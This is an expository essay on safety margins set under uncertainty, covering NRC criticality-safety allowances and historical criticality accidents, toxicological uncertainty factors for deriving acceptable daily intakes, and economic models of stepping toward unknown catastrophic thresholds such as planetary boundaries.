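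A licensee that wants a margin below 0.05 has to make a technical case, and the NRC won't go below 0.02 even under the best conditions. This floor has two main justifications. First, physicists generally don't know the cross sections to better than 1 or 2 percent, and validations commonly show biases and scatter of a few percent. Second, programmers have found code errors that changed k-effective by about 0.01 to 0.02, long after people began relying on the codes. In 2005, for instance, the NRC warned users about a possible error in how the code KENO V.a modelled certain shapes. According to the guidance, larger undiscovered errors are possible. The floor is about the size of the known errors, which are only indirect evidence about the undiscovered ones.

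Licensees wanted a smaller allowance because it would let them store more material in the same space and process it faster. Analysts had often made pessimistic assumptions, such as assuming the worst possible concentration in every tank or ignoring the neutron-absorbing steel around it. According to the NRC, such practices generally add at least several percent to the calculated k-effective. As computers improved, more realistic models removed some of this hidden margin, so the residual allowance became more important just as licensees were asking to reduce it. Reactor operators used up margin in much the same way when they justified higher power with better models.

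Some licensees tried to justify a particular allowance with statistics. They calculated the limit with two standard formulas, only one of which explicitly includes the allowance, and argued that the allowance was large enough if the formula that includes it gave the lower limit. The NRC rejects this argument because the comparison can show only that the allowance covers the statistical errors that one formula includes and the other omits. Both formulas may leave out errors caused by a programming mistake or a wrong cross section.

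The NRC accepts a smaller allowance when the experiments closely resemble the plant and expects a larger one when they don't. Analysts can measure the resemblance with a score that compares how errors in the nuclear data would affect each system. The NRC tentatively treats a score of 0.95 or more as very high similarity, and it does not accept a score below 0.90 as evidence of high similarity. Finished fuel assemblies in water would be a good case for a small allowance if the experiments used almost identical fuel. No formula converts similarity into an allowance, so the guidance leaves the decision to the reviewer's judgement.

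The final text barely differs from the draft in the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document for Fuel Cycle* (2006), published three months earlier. Both versions use 0.02 and 0.05. The draft told reviewers to consider how quickly the physics changes across a gap in the experiments, whereas the final version treats a gap as wide if it exceeds 20 percent of the data's range. A new footnote explains that the factors for reviewers to consider are not new requirements for licensees.

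Programmers have since tried to break the allowance into parts. Whisper, a tool that comes with the widely used code MCNP, sets aside 0.005 for undetected software errors and a further amount for the nuclear data, and the analyst chooses the rest. This breakdown is more informative than a single round number, but NRC's 2025 report mentions errors in some of the benchmark models from Los Alamos, where MCNP was developed, and it isn't clear how these affect Whisper's results.

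### Dry powder and water

A low k-effective does not guarantee that a system is far from an accident. The NRC's 2006 guidance gives the example of a vessel of uranium oxide powder, which is well below critical when dry but may need only water to become critical. Suppose its k-effective is 0.6 when dry and 1.02 when wet. Even if the calculation for the dry vessel were perfect and its k-effective were more than 0.3 below the limit, a burst pipe overhead would be enough to cause an accident. By contrast, the k-effective of natural uranium in ordinary water may be close to 1 but never exceeds it, however much uranium or water anyone adds.

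The guidance therefore distinguishes the margin in k-effective from the margin in the process. The margin in k-effective is the distance from the system's actual value to the value at which analysts expect it to be critical. The margin in the process is the distance in some physical quantity that could change, such as the mass of uranium, the width of a tank or the amount of water.

The residual allowance belongs to the margin in k-effective and covers only errors in the calculation. People often assume that it also covers poor control of the process, and the NRC's 2001 handbook encouraged this. In its example, an allowance of 0.02 is justified if a container's dimensions might be off by half an inch and that error changes k-effective by 0.01. The 2006 guidance rejects this reasoning. A plant that relied on the same 0.02 for a badly made container and for a mistake in the code would have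 too little if it had both. Zipay and colleagues similarly warned aircraft designers against using the safety factor to cover a rough stress analysis.

The calculation itself has to account for changes in the process. US regulations require plants to stay below critical under "normal and credible abnormal conditions", so if water could plausibly reach the powder, the analyst has to calculate k-effective with the powder wet. The calculation therefore depends heavily on which mishaps people think are credible.

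Specialists use the double contingency principle to decide how many mishaps a plant must withstand. Under this principle, a criticality accident must be impossible unless at least two unlikely and independent changes in conditions happen at the same time. The vessel of powder would meet it if, for example, water could get in only when a pipe burst and someone had also left the lid off. As with repeated inspections for cracks, the protection is much weaker if the two events are not independent, for example because the same repair crew opened the lid and damaged the pipe.

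The NRC doesn't require a plant to stay below critical once two such failures have occurred. It also lets plants use a higher limit on k-effective for abnormal conditions than for normal ones, because abnormal conditions are unlikely.

### Twenty-two accidents

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) covers 60 accidental chain reactions. According to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, 38 of them happened in experiments in which researchers meant to reach criticality but made a mistake or something unexpected happened. The other 22 happened between 1953 and 1999 in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, and killed nine people.

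The committee traces all 22 process accidents to an unintended build-up of fissile material. In 21 of them the material was in a solution or mixed with a liquid. Liquids leak and flow into places they shouldn't, and dissolved uranium or plutonium can sustain a chain reaction in much smaller amounts.

One of them closely resembled the NRC's example of powder and water. Workers at a Soviet fuel plant moved uranium oxide powder through pipes by vacuum, with two filters to keep it out of the water in the vacuum system. After an accident there in November 1965, investigators found that the first filter was missing and the second was loose. Powder had collected in a vessel of water until it became critical. The rules required staff to sample the water, which would probably have revealed the uranium, but they had not done so since production restarted in October.

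Six weeks later, an operator at the Soviet nuclear complex of Mayak telephoned the laboratory to ask for the uranium content of residue batch 1726. It was 44 percent, but the laboratory mistakenly gave the figure for batch 1826, 0.32 percent. Workers then loaded about 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. No calculation of k-effective could have prevented this, because the limit was adequate and the operator thought the batch was well under it. Over the next two or three years, Mayak replaced about 94 percent of the process equipment there with vessels of a safer shape. A narrow enough vessel loses so many neutrons that the solution in it can't become critical, even if the laboratory reports the wrong uranium content.

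That protection works only if people use the right vessel. In 1968, in another building at Mayak, workers broke the rules by storing plutonium solution in a 60-litre container, and it went critical while one of them was pouring. The shift supervisor later went back in, against orders, and did something to the container that set off a larger burst. He died about a month afterwards.

The accident at Tokaimura in Japan, on 30 September 1999, also involved a change of vessel. The approved process used narrow columns. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, describes three successive changes to the process, the last of which replaced the columns with a wider tank. Safety then depended on a rule limiting the tank to one batch of 2.4 kilograms of uranium, but the workers put in seven batches. The plant's limit was 16 kilograms for its usual uranium, which contained 3 to 5 percent uranium-235,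 but the uranium for this order contained 18.8 percent. The chain reaction lasted about 20 hours, and *Criticality Accident at Fuel Fabrication Plant*, a training text, records that two workers died.

NRC (2000) found that no equipment had failed. The company had laid off about a third of its staff in the previous year and was under pressure to deliver the order. Two of the three workers had never run the process before. The company had written its own procedure and not shown it to the regulator, because it knew the regulator would reject it. Accounts differ on how much its safety staff knew. The CEA reports that they had approved the first two changes, while the NRC found that the safety division had not approved the revised procedure. The regulator had concluded years earlier that there was "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures, so the plant had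 no criticality alarm. The NRC judged that the controls meant to satisfy the double contingency principle had been "compromised and lost".

*DOE Review of Criticality Accidents* (2001), a NANOG mailing-list post that recommended the Los Alamos review to internet engineers, highlights the review's observation that no accident had only one cause. The four accidents described above began with a missing filter, a misheard number or a vessel of the wrong shape, and none began with a wrong value of k-effective.

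The accident record doesn't show that the residual allowance is unnecessary, since the record would look much the same if the allowance were preventing accidents from code errors. The code errors that programmers have found are better evidence that the allowance is useful, because an allowance of 0.05 would have absorbed them. But the accidents show that an allowance on k-effective gives little protection against changes in the process. At Tokaimura, workers put in about seven times the permitted mass of uranium, and a slightly lower limit on k-effective would probably have made no difference.

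The industry could learn from these accidents because the damage was local. According to the NCSD Education Committee, everyone who died had been within about a metre of the accident, and workers could usually use the equipment again after a modest clean-up. The committee credits the later fall in accidents to better standards, sturdier designs, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons between plants. As of 2020, it knew of no process accident since Tokaimura.

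## Extrapolation from animals to people: uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists set limits for people from animal tests, because they can't raise a person's dose until it causes illness, as Airbus could load a wing until it broke. They also have no fixed point like a k-effective of 1. They find a dose that harms animals, take a dose somewhat below it, and divide that, usually by 100. The result is the amount a person may take in every day for life. The factor of 100 has to allow for differences between rats and people, and among people.

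### From a tested dose to a permitted one

In a typical long-term study, toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses for two years and leave one group undosed. Suppose that the doses are 10, 30 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that only the rats on 100 develop more liver damage than the undosed ones. The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is then 30. It is the highest tested dose at which the study saw no harm. The lowest dose that did cause harm, 100 in this case, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level, or LOAEL. The rest is one division:

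acceptable daily intake = NOAEL / uncertainty factor = 30 / 100 = 0.3 milligrams per kilogram

For a person who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 21 milligrams a day.

The weak point of the NOAEL is that a study may fail to observe harm that occurs at that dose. If none of 10 rats in a group falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 rats, it could be no higher than 3 percent. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, report that some NOAELs correspond to effects as large as 25 percent. Because small studies tend to miss harm that larger ones would find, they produce higher NOAELs and therefore higher permitted intakes. In nuclear criticality safety, by contrast, scattered or scarce evidence lowers the limit.

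The benchmark dose is a newer starting point that corrects this. Toxicologists choose a small effect, such as a 5 percent loss of body weight, fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups, and read off the dose that produces the effect. They use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval, so a poor study with a wide interval gives a lower permitted intake. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) analyzes a set of rat data in which the dose that reduces body weight by 5 percent lies between 5.6 and 11 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing the lower figure by 100 gives a permitted intake of 0.056 milligrams per kilogram.

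The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends the benchmark dose where the data allow it. Its current advice is in Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*.

### How 100 became ten times ten

The hundredfold margin goes back to a 1954 article by Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, Lehman and Fitzhugh reasoned that people may be more sensitive than animals, that people differ from one another, that some people are ill while laboratory animals are healthy, and that chemicals in food may strengthen each other's effects. They had a few comparisons between people and animals, which suggested, for example, that people were 4 times as sensitive as dogs to dietary arsenic and 10 times as sensitive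 as rats to fluorine. But they did not calculate the 100 from these comparisons, and Martin and colleagues call it arbitrary.

An international expert committee on food additives adopted the number after a meeting in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee gave a longer list of reasons, which included the difficulty of estimating how much of an additive people eat.

Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists came to interpret the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences among people, which left no allowance for chemicals acting together. In 1981 an international meeting on pesticide residues decided that mixtures required no change in the method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there were very few data on them. As Martin and colleagues point out, the meeting did not argue that 100 was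 large enough to cover mixtures. The factor stayed at 100 even though it now had fewer things to cover, and there was no calculation to revise because nobody had derived it from the original list.

Mixtures may matter even if each chemical is nearly harmless. If 100 chemicals each harm one person in 10,000 and act independently, together they harm about 1 percent of people.

### Further factors

Toxicologists divide by more than 100 if the evidence is weaker than a lifetime study with a clear NOAEL. The table compares the factors that Dourson and Stara described in 1983 with those that EFSA now recommends.

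| Reason for dividing | Dourson and Stara | Bennekou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People may be more sensitive than animals | 10 | 10 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 | 10 |
| The study lasted about 90 days instead of a lifetime | 10 | 2 |
| Every tested dose caused harm, so there is only a LOAEL | 1 to 10 | The ratio between neighbouring doses in the study |

Dourson and Stara work through an example in which mice tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram a day in a 90-day study. The first three factors multiply to 1,000, so the permitted intake is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 7 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person. They then replace each factor of ten with a typical difference: 2.4 for differences among individuals, 13.3 for the difference in size between mice and people, and 2 for the length of the study. These multiply to about 64, so the permitted intake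 rises to about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, sixteen times as high. With EFSA's factors, the total would be 200 and the permitted intake 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

The factor for short studies fell from 10 to 2 partly because rats eat less for their weight as they grow. Most feeding studies keep the concentration of the chemical in the food constant, so the dose per kilogram falls as the rats get older. One analysis of pesticide studies found that NOAELs from 90-day studies in rats were typically 2.5 times as high as those from lifetime studies. The average dose that male rats received from the same food was also 1.7 times as high in the shorter studies, which explains much of the difference.

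The old factor of 10 also aims to cover nearly all cases, while the new factor of 2 is close to the typical ratio. In the 52 comparisons that Dourson and Stara used, a factor of 10 was enough about 96 percent of the time. In the pesticide analysis, a quarter of the rat ratios were above 5.1. Bennekou and colleagues defend the lower factor by arguing that ratios approach 1 when studies are well designed, but they don't allow it for chemicals that build up in the body.

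There is no standard factor for a missing study, such as a reproduction test. EFSA leaves the choice of factor to expert judgement, but prefers to obtain the study if it can. The US Food and Drug Administration used to recommend a total factor of 2,000 when the only data came from a short study in a single species.

### Splitting the tens

In the early 1990s the toxicologist A. G. Renwick proposed dividing each factor of ten into two parts, one for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical) and one for toxicodynamics (how strongly the body reacts to a given amount of the chemical in the blood). In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a modified version, which divides the factor for differences between species into 4.0 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics, and the factor for differences among people into two equal parts of 3.16.

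If researchers have measured one of these differences for a particular chemical, the measured value replaces the default factor for that difference. For example, if people clear a chemical from the blood half as fast as rats, the factor of 4.0 for differences in how the body handles a chemical becomes 2, and the total falls from 100 to 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50. When EFSA assessed certain flame retardants, it didn't need the factor of 4.0 because it compared the amounts in the bodies of animals and people directly.

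The total can also rise. Some people inherit a slow version of CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. One review estimated that protecting 99 percent of these people from chemicals that the body relies on this enzyme to break down would require replacing one of the 3.16 factors with 52. The total would then be about 1,600.

Renwick chose the parts using little data, mostly on a few drugs and sweeteners. According to Martin and colleagues, Renwick admitted that the data would have supported a full 10 for species differences in toxicokinetics alone, but chose values that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" The default parts are therefore not independent evidence that 100 is right, but they are still useful because researchers can measure them for a particular chemical and see whether the default was too high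 or too low.

### Testing the ten for species

Toxicologists have compared doses that harm animals with doses that harm people for a few groups of chemicals. For a set of poisonous metals, the dose per kilogram that harmed rats was between 2.5 and 152 times the dose that harmed people, with a geometric mean of 12. For pesticides, the mean ratio was about 11 for single doses and 2.9 for repeated doses. Repeated doses are closer to the exposure that an acceptable daily intake covers, but the 2.9 comes from only six comparisons.

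Cancer drugs provide more data because doctors give patients doses close to the highest they can tolerate. A study of 61 such drugs compared this dose with the dose that killed a tenth of the animals. The animal dose was more than 10 times the human dose for 37 percent of the drugs in mice and 19 percent in rats, but only 3 percent in dogs. The comparison is imperfect because the patients were seriously ill, the drugs were usually injected over a short period, and a dose that kills some animals is very different from a NOAEL.

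The results fit a general pattern in which small animals tolerate more per kilogram because their bodies work faster. Toxicologists often correct for this by dividing a rat's dose per kilogram by about 4 and a mouse's by about 7. If that correction is right on average, most of the tenfold factor only makes up for size. The remaining factor, 2.5 for rat studies and about 1.4 for mouse studies, is what is left to cover chemicals to which people are unusually sensitive.

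### Testing the ten for people

Dourson and Stara tested the second factor of ten with 490 results from lethal-dose experiments on rats. For each result, they calculated how much the dose that kills half the rats would have to be reduced to kill about 1 in 1,000. A tenfold reduction was enough in 92 percent of cases, and the average reduction needed was only 2.4-fold. However, laboratory rats are much more alike than people. Dourson and Stara also cite a sixfold difference in sensitivity among children and a three- to fivefold difference between children and adults, which they combine into an estimated 18- to 30-fold difference among people in general. They nevertheless conclude that a factor of 10 is "somewhat reasonable" until better data are available.

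Later studies used measurements from people. Renwick and Lazarus estimated that a factor of 10 would fail to protect the most sensitive 162 in every million healthy adults. Hattis and colleagues estimated how many people would react to a tenth of the dose that affects 5 percent of the population. Their estimate was nearly 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical, but a figure high enough to cover 95 percent of chemicals was about 2 in 1,000.

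Whether these figures are acceptable depends on the goal, and no law sets one. Hattis and colleagues suggested that fewer than 1 person in 100,000 should suffer even a minor effect, with 95 percent confidence. By that standard, a factor of ten is too small, even for healthy adults. It may still prevent most serious illness, because the standard counts minor effects.

Researchers have given children particular attention, especially after a 1996 US pesticide law led to a debate about whether they need another factor of 10. Martin and colleagues reproduce ratios between children and adults that Dourson and colleagues (2002) calculated from several earlier datasets. Children tolerated 1.3 to 4.1 times as much per kilogram as adults for each of 15 cancer drugs. But newborns cleared a third of 24 other drugs so slowly that the factor of 3.16 for toxicokinetics was too small.

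Age probably explains the difference. In a separate set of 44 drugs, 70 percent of premature babies in their first week kept a drug in their bodies more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult. So did about a quarter of full-term babies up to two months old, but no older children. Most children would therefore not need an extra factor of ten to account for how quickly they clear drugs. EFSA does not apply its ordinary intake limits to babies under 16 weeks, who have separate guidance.

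How quickly a child clears a drug is a poor guide to damage to a developing organ, though. Standard long-term studies would miss such damage because they start with animals several weeks old. Some agencies therefore add a factor of up to 10 if nobody has tested for it.

### What multiplying does

Some toxicologists argue that multiplying several cautious factors makes the result far too cautious, since few chemicals will be near the worst case for every factor at once. Their argument is correct under certain assumptions.

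Suppose that the factor a chemical really needs for species differences follows a lognormal curve with a median of 1, and that 10 is the 95th percentile. Suppose that the same is true of the factor for differences among people, and that the two are independent. The logarithm of 10 is 1, and the 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1 / 1.645 = 0.608. When we multiply the factors, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the sum is 0.608 × √2 = 0.860. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so:

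2 / 0.860 = 2.33 standard deviations

About 99 percent of a normal curve lies below that point, so two factors that each cover 95 percent of chemicals together cover about 99 percent. A combined factor of 26 would cover 95 percent. A third factor of the same kind would raise the coverage to 99.8 percent.

The answer changes if the assumptions do:

| Assumption about the two factors | Chemicals for which 100 is enough |
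|---|---|
| Independent, both medians 1 | 99% |
| Correlation of 0.5, both medians 1 | 97% |
| Perfect correlation, both medians 1 | 95% |
| Independent, one median 4 and the other 1 | 95% |
| Independent, both medians 4 | 82% |

(In the last two rows, the spread is the same as in the first.)

Correlation is plausible because the same enzyme can cause both the difference between species and the difference among people. For example, rats clear chemicals that depend on the enzyme CYP1A2, which also breaks down caffeine, about six times as fast as people do, so the default of 4.0 for differences between species is too low. Newborns clear these chemicals more slowly than adults, and Renwick and colleagues conceded that the default for differences among people would not protect newborns either.

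The medians matter more, and a median of 1 is hard to defend for either factor. The difference in size between rats and people alone requires a factor of about 4 for a typical chemical. The factor for variation among people measures how much more sensitive a sensitive person is than a typical one, so it is above 1 for any chemical to which people vary in sensitivity.

Martin and colleagues calculated how often a factor of 100 is enough, using distributions based on data from cancer drugs for the difference between species and from mostly healthy adults for the difference among people. It was enough for 85 percent of substances if the animal study used rats and 76 percent if it used mice. In other published calculations, the share of substances for which 100 is too small ranges from under 5 percent to nearly 40 percent, depending largely on the distributions the researchers chose.

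Martin and colleagues conclude that the default uncertainty factor is not a worst case and that its designers never intended it to be one. The evidence supports them, but it does not show that current limits are harming people, since they also say that nobody can tell whether the default overestimates or underestimates the risk overall. Experience is unlikely to settle the question. When a Comet airliner broke up, everyone knew the design had failed, but if a food additive damaged the liver of one person in a thousand, doctors would probably blame something else.

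EFSA has kept the uncertainty factor of 100. Bennekou and colleagues think any change needs international agreement because countries around the world use the factor, and they recommend that a group of international experts review its scientific basis.

### Distributions in place of factors

A method that WHO developed in parallel with Chiu and Slob's work replaces each fixed factor with a distribution. It first requires someone to decide what the limit should achieve: how large an effect to prevent, in what share of the population, and with how much confidence. It then calculates:

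human dose = animal dose / (size × other species differences × differences among people)

In Chiu and Slob's rat example, the goal is that no more than 1 percent of people should lose over 5 percent of their body weight. A computer draws a value for each quantity at random from its distribution, does the division, and repeats this ten million times. The results, with 90 percent intervals in milligrams per kilogram a day, are as follows:

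1. The dose that has this effect on the rats is between 5.6 and 11.
2. After the adjustments for size and other species differences, the dose that has the same effect on a typical person is between 0.53 and 5.5.
3. After the adjustment for differences among people, the dose that has the effect on the most sensitive 1 percent is between 0.031 and 1.4.

A cautious regulator would set the limit at 0.031, which has a 95 percent chance of meeting the goal. The ordinary method, dividing by 100, gives 0.056. The two limits are close, but the ordinary one is only "presumed to be safe", with no statement of what it protects against. If a town's water exceeds an ordinary limit, toxicologists can say only that they can't exclude a risk. With the distributions, they can estimate how many people a given dose might affect, and the town can weigh that against the cost of cleaner water.

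The upper end of the interval in the third step is about 45 times its lower end, and much of this width is epistemic uncertainty about how much people vary. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a study of the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, uses WHO's spreadsheet, which assumes that a typical person and the most sensitive 1 percent differ by a factor of somewhere between 2.2 and 42. The usual factor of 10 is well inside that range. For HFPO-DA, the spreadsheet gave a limit of 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 0.001 using fixed factors.

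The method depends on the quality of its distributions, which come largely from data on drugs that researchers could ethically give to volunteers and patients. It also exposes choices that regulators may find uncomfortable, such as how many people a limit may leave affected. A limit that allows an effect in 1 percent of people accepts a thousand times as many cases as the 1 in 100,000 that Hattis and colleagues proposed, but a stricter goal means relying on the far tail of the distribution. The US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet officially adopted a probabilistic method, according to the HFPO-DA study, and EFSA so far only recommends looking into one.

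### Chemicals with no safe dose

Dividing a NOAEL by 100 makes sense if there is a threshold, a dose below which no harm occurs. Many carcinogens damage DNA, and in principle a single damaged cell can grow into a tumour. These chemicals may have no threshold, in which case a lower dose would only reduce the chance of cancer.

A study that finds no tumours in 50 animals is compatible with a true risk of nearly 6 percent. If risk is proportional to dose, a hundredth of the dose used in the study could still give cancer to almost 600 people in a million, so calling it an acceptable daily intake would be misleading. In 1972 the toxicologist C. S. Weil suggested dividing the lowest dose that caused harm by 5,000 for carcinogens. He multiplied the usual factor of 100 by 5 for the lack of a NOAEL and by 10 because cancer is generally irreversible. Dourson and Stara report that US agencies did not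 recommend uncertainty factors for carcinogens.

Regulators have generally used linear extrapolation instead, both for carcinogens that damage DNA and for those whose mechanism is unknown. They estimate the dose that causes tumours in, say, 10 percent of animals, take the lower end of its confidence interval, and draw a straight line from there down to zero risk at zero dose. They then choose a risk they are willing to accept and read the dose off the line. In mouse data on stomach tumours that Chiu and Slob analyze, the corresponding dose for people is 0.022 milligrams per kilogram a day at a risk of 1 in 100, and 0.00022 at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

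The straight line is an assumption, because no study is large enough to measure a risk of 1 in 10,000. Chiu and Slob applied their own method to the same tumours under two different assumptions. They first assumed that tumours occur by chance and that each person's probability of getting one rises with the dose. This put the dose for a risk of 1 in 10,000 between 0.00018 and 0.040. They then assumed that each person has an unknown threshold, which put the dose for the same risk between 0.0013 and 0.25. The straight line gives a figure near the bottom of the first range and below the second, so in this example it is cautious under either assumption.

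More recently, researchers have suggested using a margin of exposure for carcinogens that damage DNA. The assessor divides the dose that causes a small but measurable increase in tumours in animals by the dose that people take in. If the first is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day and the second is 0.001, the margin is 1,000. This avoids guessing the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses, but it doesn't produce a permitted intake, so regulators still have to decide what margin is large enough.

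## Theory and experiments on limits whose position is unknown

Sometimes nobody has reached the failure point, no theory gives its position, and there is no substitute to test, such as a rat or a test specimen. People then know only that the levels reached so far were safe. They can still estimate the risk of going further, but the estimate depends heavily on where they think the limit could be.

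### The risk of the next step

One simple assumption is that the limit is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude up to some maximum b, so that it is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If level x has proved safe, the limit must lie between x and b. The chance that multiplying the level by m will cross it is the length of the step divided by the length of the remaining range, both measured in logarithms:

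chance of crossing = ln(m) / ln(b/x)

If the maximum is 1,000 times the safe level, a fourfold step carries a risk of 1.39/6.91, or about 20 percent, and a 1.5-fold step carries a risk of about 6 percent.

After one safe fourfold step, the maximum is only 250 times the safe level, and the next fourfold step carries a risk of 25 percent. The risk keeps rising because each safe step rules out part of the range where the limit could be, while the limit must still be below b.

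Under a power law, there is no maximum. Each time the level quadruples, the chance that the limit is still higher falls by the same proportion, so if one fourfold step carries a risk of 20 percent, every later one does too.

Safe steps can also be reassuring. Suppose every fourfold step carries the same unknown risk of crossing the limit, and any risk from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely at the outset. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of crossing on the next step after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2). After three safe steps, the risk on the next is therefore 20 percent, and it falls with each further safe step.

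| Fourfold step | Any order of magnitude equally likely | Power law | Same unknown risk at every step | Any value equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Third | 34% | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| Fourth | 50% | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Fifth | 100% | 20% | 11% | 100% |

The last column uses the same maximum as the first, but spreads the limit evenly over ordinary numbers instead of orders of magnitude. A step from 1 to 4 then covers only 3 of the 999 units in which the limit could lie. The first step is therefore more than sixty times as risky in the first column as in the last, so an assumption that the limit "could be anywhere" must also specify the scale. The maximum matters too. In the first column, a maximum of a million times the safe level would halve the risk of the first step, and a maximum of 30 times would double it.

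A record of safe steps is unlikely to be long enough to show which column is right. Titton (2026) notes in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that it is difficult to assign any prior probability to many climate tipping points.

Smaller steps alone don't reduce the total risk. In the first column, a doubling carries a risk of 10 percent and a second doubling 11 percent, which together equal the 20 percent risk of one fourfold step. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert 2017) gives the general formula. If L(s) is the original chance that the limit lies above s, the chance of getting safely from s to s + d is L(s + d)/L(s). When the chances for several steps are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on the start and end points. Smaller steps help if people can learn between them, for example by spotting a warning sign, or if a small overshoot does less harm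 than a large one.

### When to stop

Diekert, an economist, applies this formula to a freshwater reservoir near the sea. If its users take too much in a year, salt water will seep in and ruin it permanently. They know that their present use is safe, but not how much more they could safely take.

Diekert proves that a single owner should either stay at the present level for good or take one step and then stay. The owner learns nothing from a safe year at the same level, so if it was right to stay last year, it is right to stay this year. Two small steps are as risky as one large step to the same level, so splitting the step would only postpone the benefit.

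For example, suppose the owner can take at most 100 units a year, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between the safe level and 100, and the owner cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. If 20 units are known to be safe, the best choice is to go straight to 50. The chance of ruining the reservoir is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, but the average outcome is 0.625 × 50, or about 31 units a year, which is more than 20. If 40 units are known to be safe, the owner should still go to 50, at a risk of 17 percent. If 50 or more are known to be safe, the owner should not go any higher. The optimal step gets smaller as the safe level rises, because there is less to gain and more to lose.

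A 37.5 percent chance of ruin is optimal here only because a ruined reservoir is valued at zero rather than at a loss. If the salt water also did damage worth 60 units a year to nearby farms, the owner should stop at the safe level of 20. Taking one more unit would gain 1 but carry a 1 in 80 chance of losing 80 (the 20 units of water and the 60 of damage), so the expected loss would cancel the gain.

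*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020) derives a more general form of this rule. Going a little further is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the probability of crossing the limit multiplied by the loss, with the loss discounted if it would come later. A large enough loss can therefore justify stopping even when the next step is very unlikely to cross the limit.

With several users, each gets the whole benefit of taking more water but bears only part of the risk, so they usually take too large a step. They may also empty the reservoir immediately, since holding back is pointless if everyone else is about to drain it. But if the safe level is valuable enough, there is a second stable outcome in which everyone stays at that level for fear of ruining the reservoir.

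Advancing in several steps can be better when the damage grows with the size of the overshoot, as in a climate model by Lemoine and Traeger that Diekert cites.

### Delayed catastrophes

Diekert's users find out immediately whether they have gone too far. Liski and Salanié study what happens when the catastrophe comes only after a delay of unknown length. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, might already be melting irreversibly without anyone knowing for sure.

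When crossing a limit leads to catastrophe only after a delay, the lack of immediate harm does not show that a step was safe, but years without a catastrophe are evidence that it was. Suppose that the last step had a 20 percent chance of crossing the limit, and that half of all catastrophes would occur within five years, half of the rest within the next five, and so on. If nothing has happened after five years, the chance that the limit has been crossed is 0.10/0.90, or 11 percent. After ten years it is 6 percent, and after twenty it is 1.5 percent. Someone who reached the present level slowly therefore has better evidence that it is safe than someone who got there last year. This is a good reason to pause between steps, but only if the pauses are long compared with the delay.

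The best policy while waiting depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. For cases where it would, Liski and Salanié compare the decision-maker to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back at the first crack and will be better off close to the shore when the ice breaks. The best policy may then be to retreat, wait, and later return to the earlier level or go beyond it. They suggest that this could justify a strict lockdown followed by gradual reopening during a pandemic. If retreating wouldn't help, then in their model, the more likely it is that the limit has already been crossed, the more the decision-maker should take while it is still possible.

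*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a decision-maker whose actions build up irreversibly, like carbon dioxide in the air. The decision-maker cannot see when the total crosses the limit, but from then on there is a constant risk of catastrophe. The decision-maker is more cautious at first because nothing added can be removed, and becomes more cautious still as time passes without a catastrophe, because survival suggests that the limit has not been crossed and that there is still something to protect. This caution disappears when the total nears the top of the range of possible limits, because the decision-maker is then almost sure that the limit has been crossed and has little reason left to hold back.

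Some economists instead model a catastrophe as the breakdown of a machine under pressure. There is no fixed limit, and the risk continues for as long as the machine runs. Staying at the present level, which is permanently safe in Diekert's reservoir model, would only keep the risk from rising in this one. *Resource management under catastrophic threats*, a survey of this literature, concludes that the best response depends strongly on what triggers the catastrophe, what form the damage takes and what happens afterwards. The economics therefore gives no single rule for unknown limits, but any rule would need to take these three facts into account.

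### Planetary boundaries

People often have to set a limit before they know where the failure point is. One approach is to estimate the range it could lie in and put the limit at the cautious end. In 2009 the environmental scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues did this for several "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure on the Earth. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) discusses the boundary for carbon dioxide. Evidence from the distant past suggested that the polar ice sheets become unstable between 350 and 550 parts per million, and Rockström and colleagues chose 350. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar case for a low cap on the computation used to train AI models.

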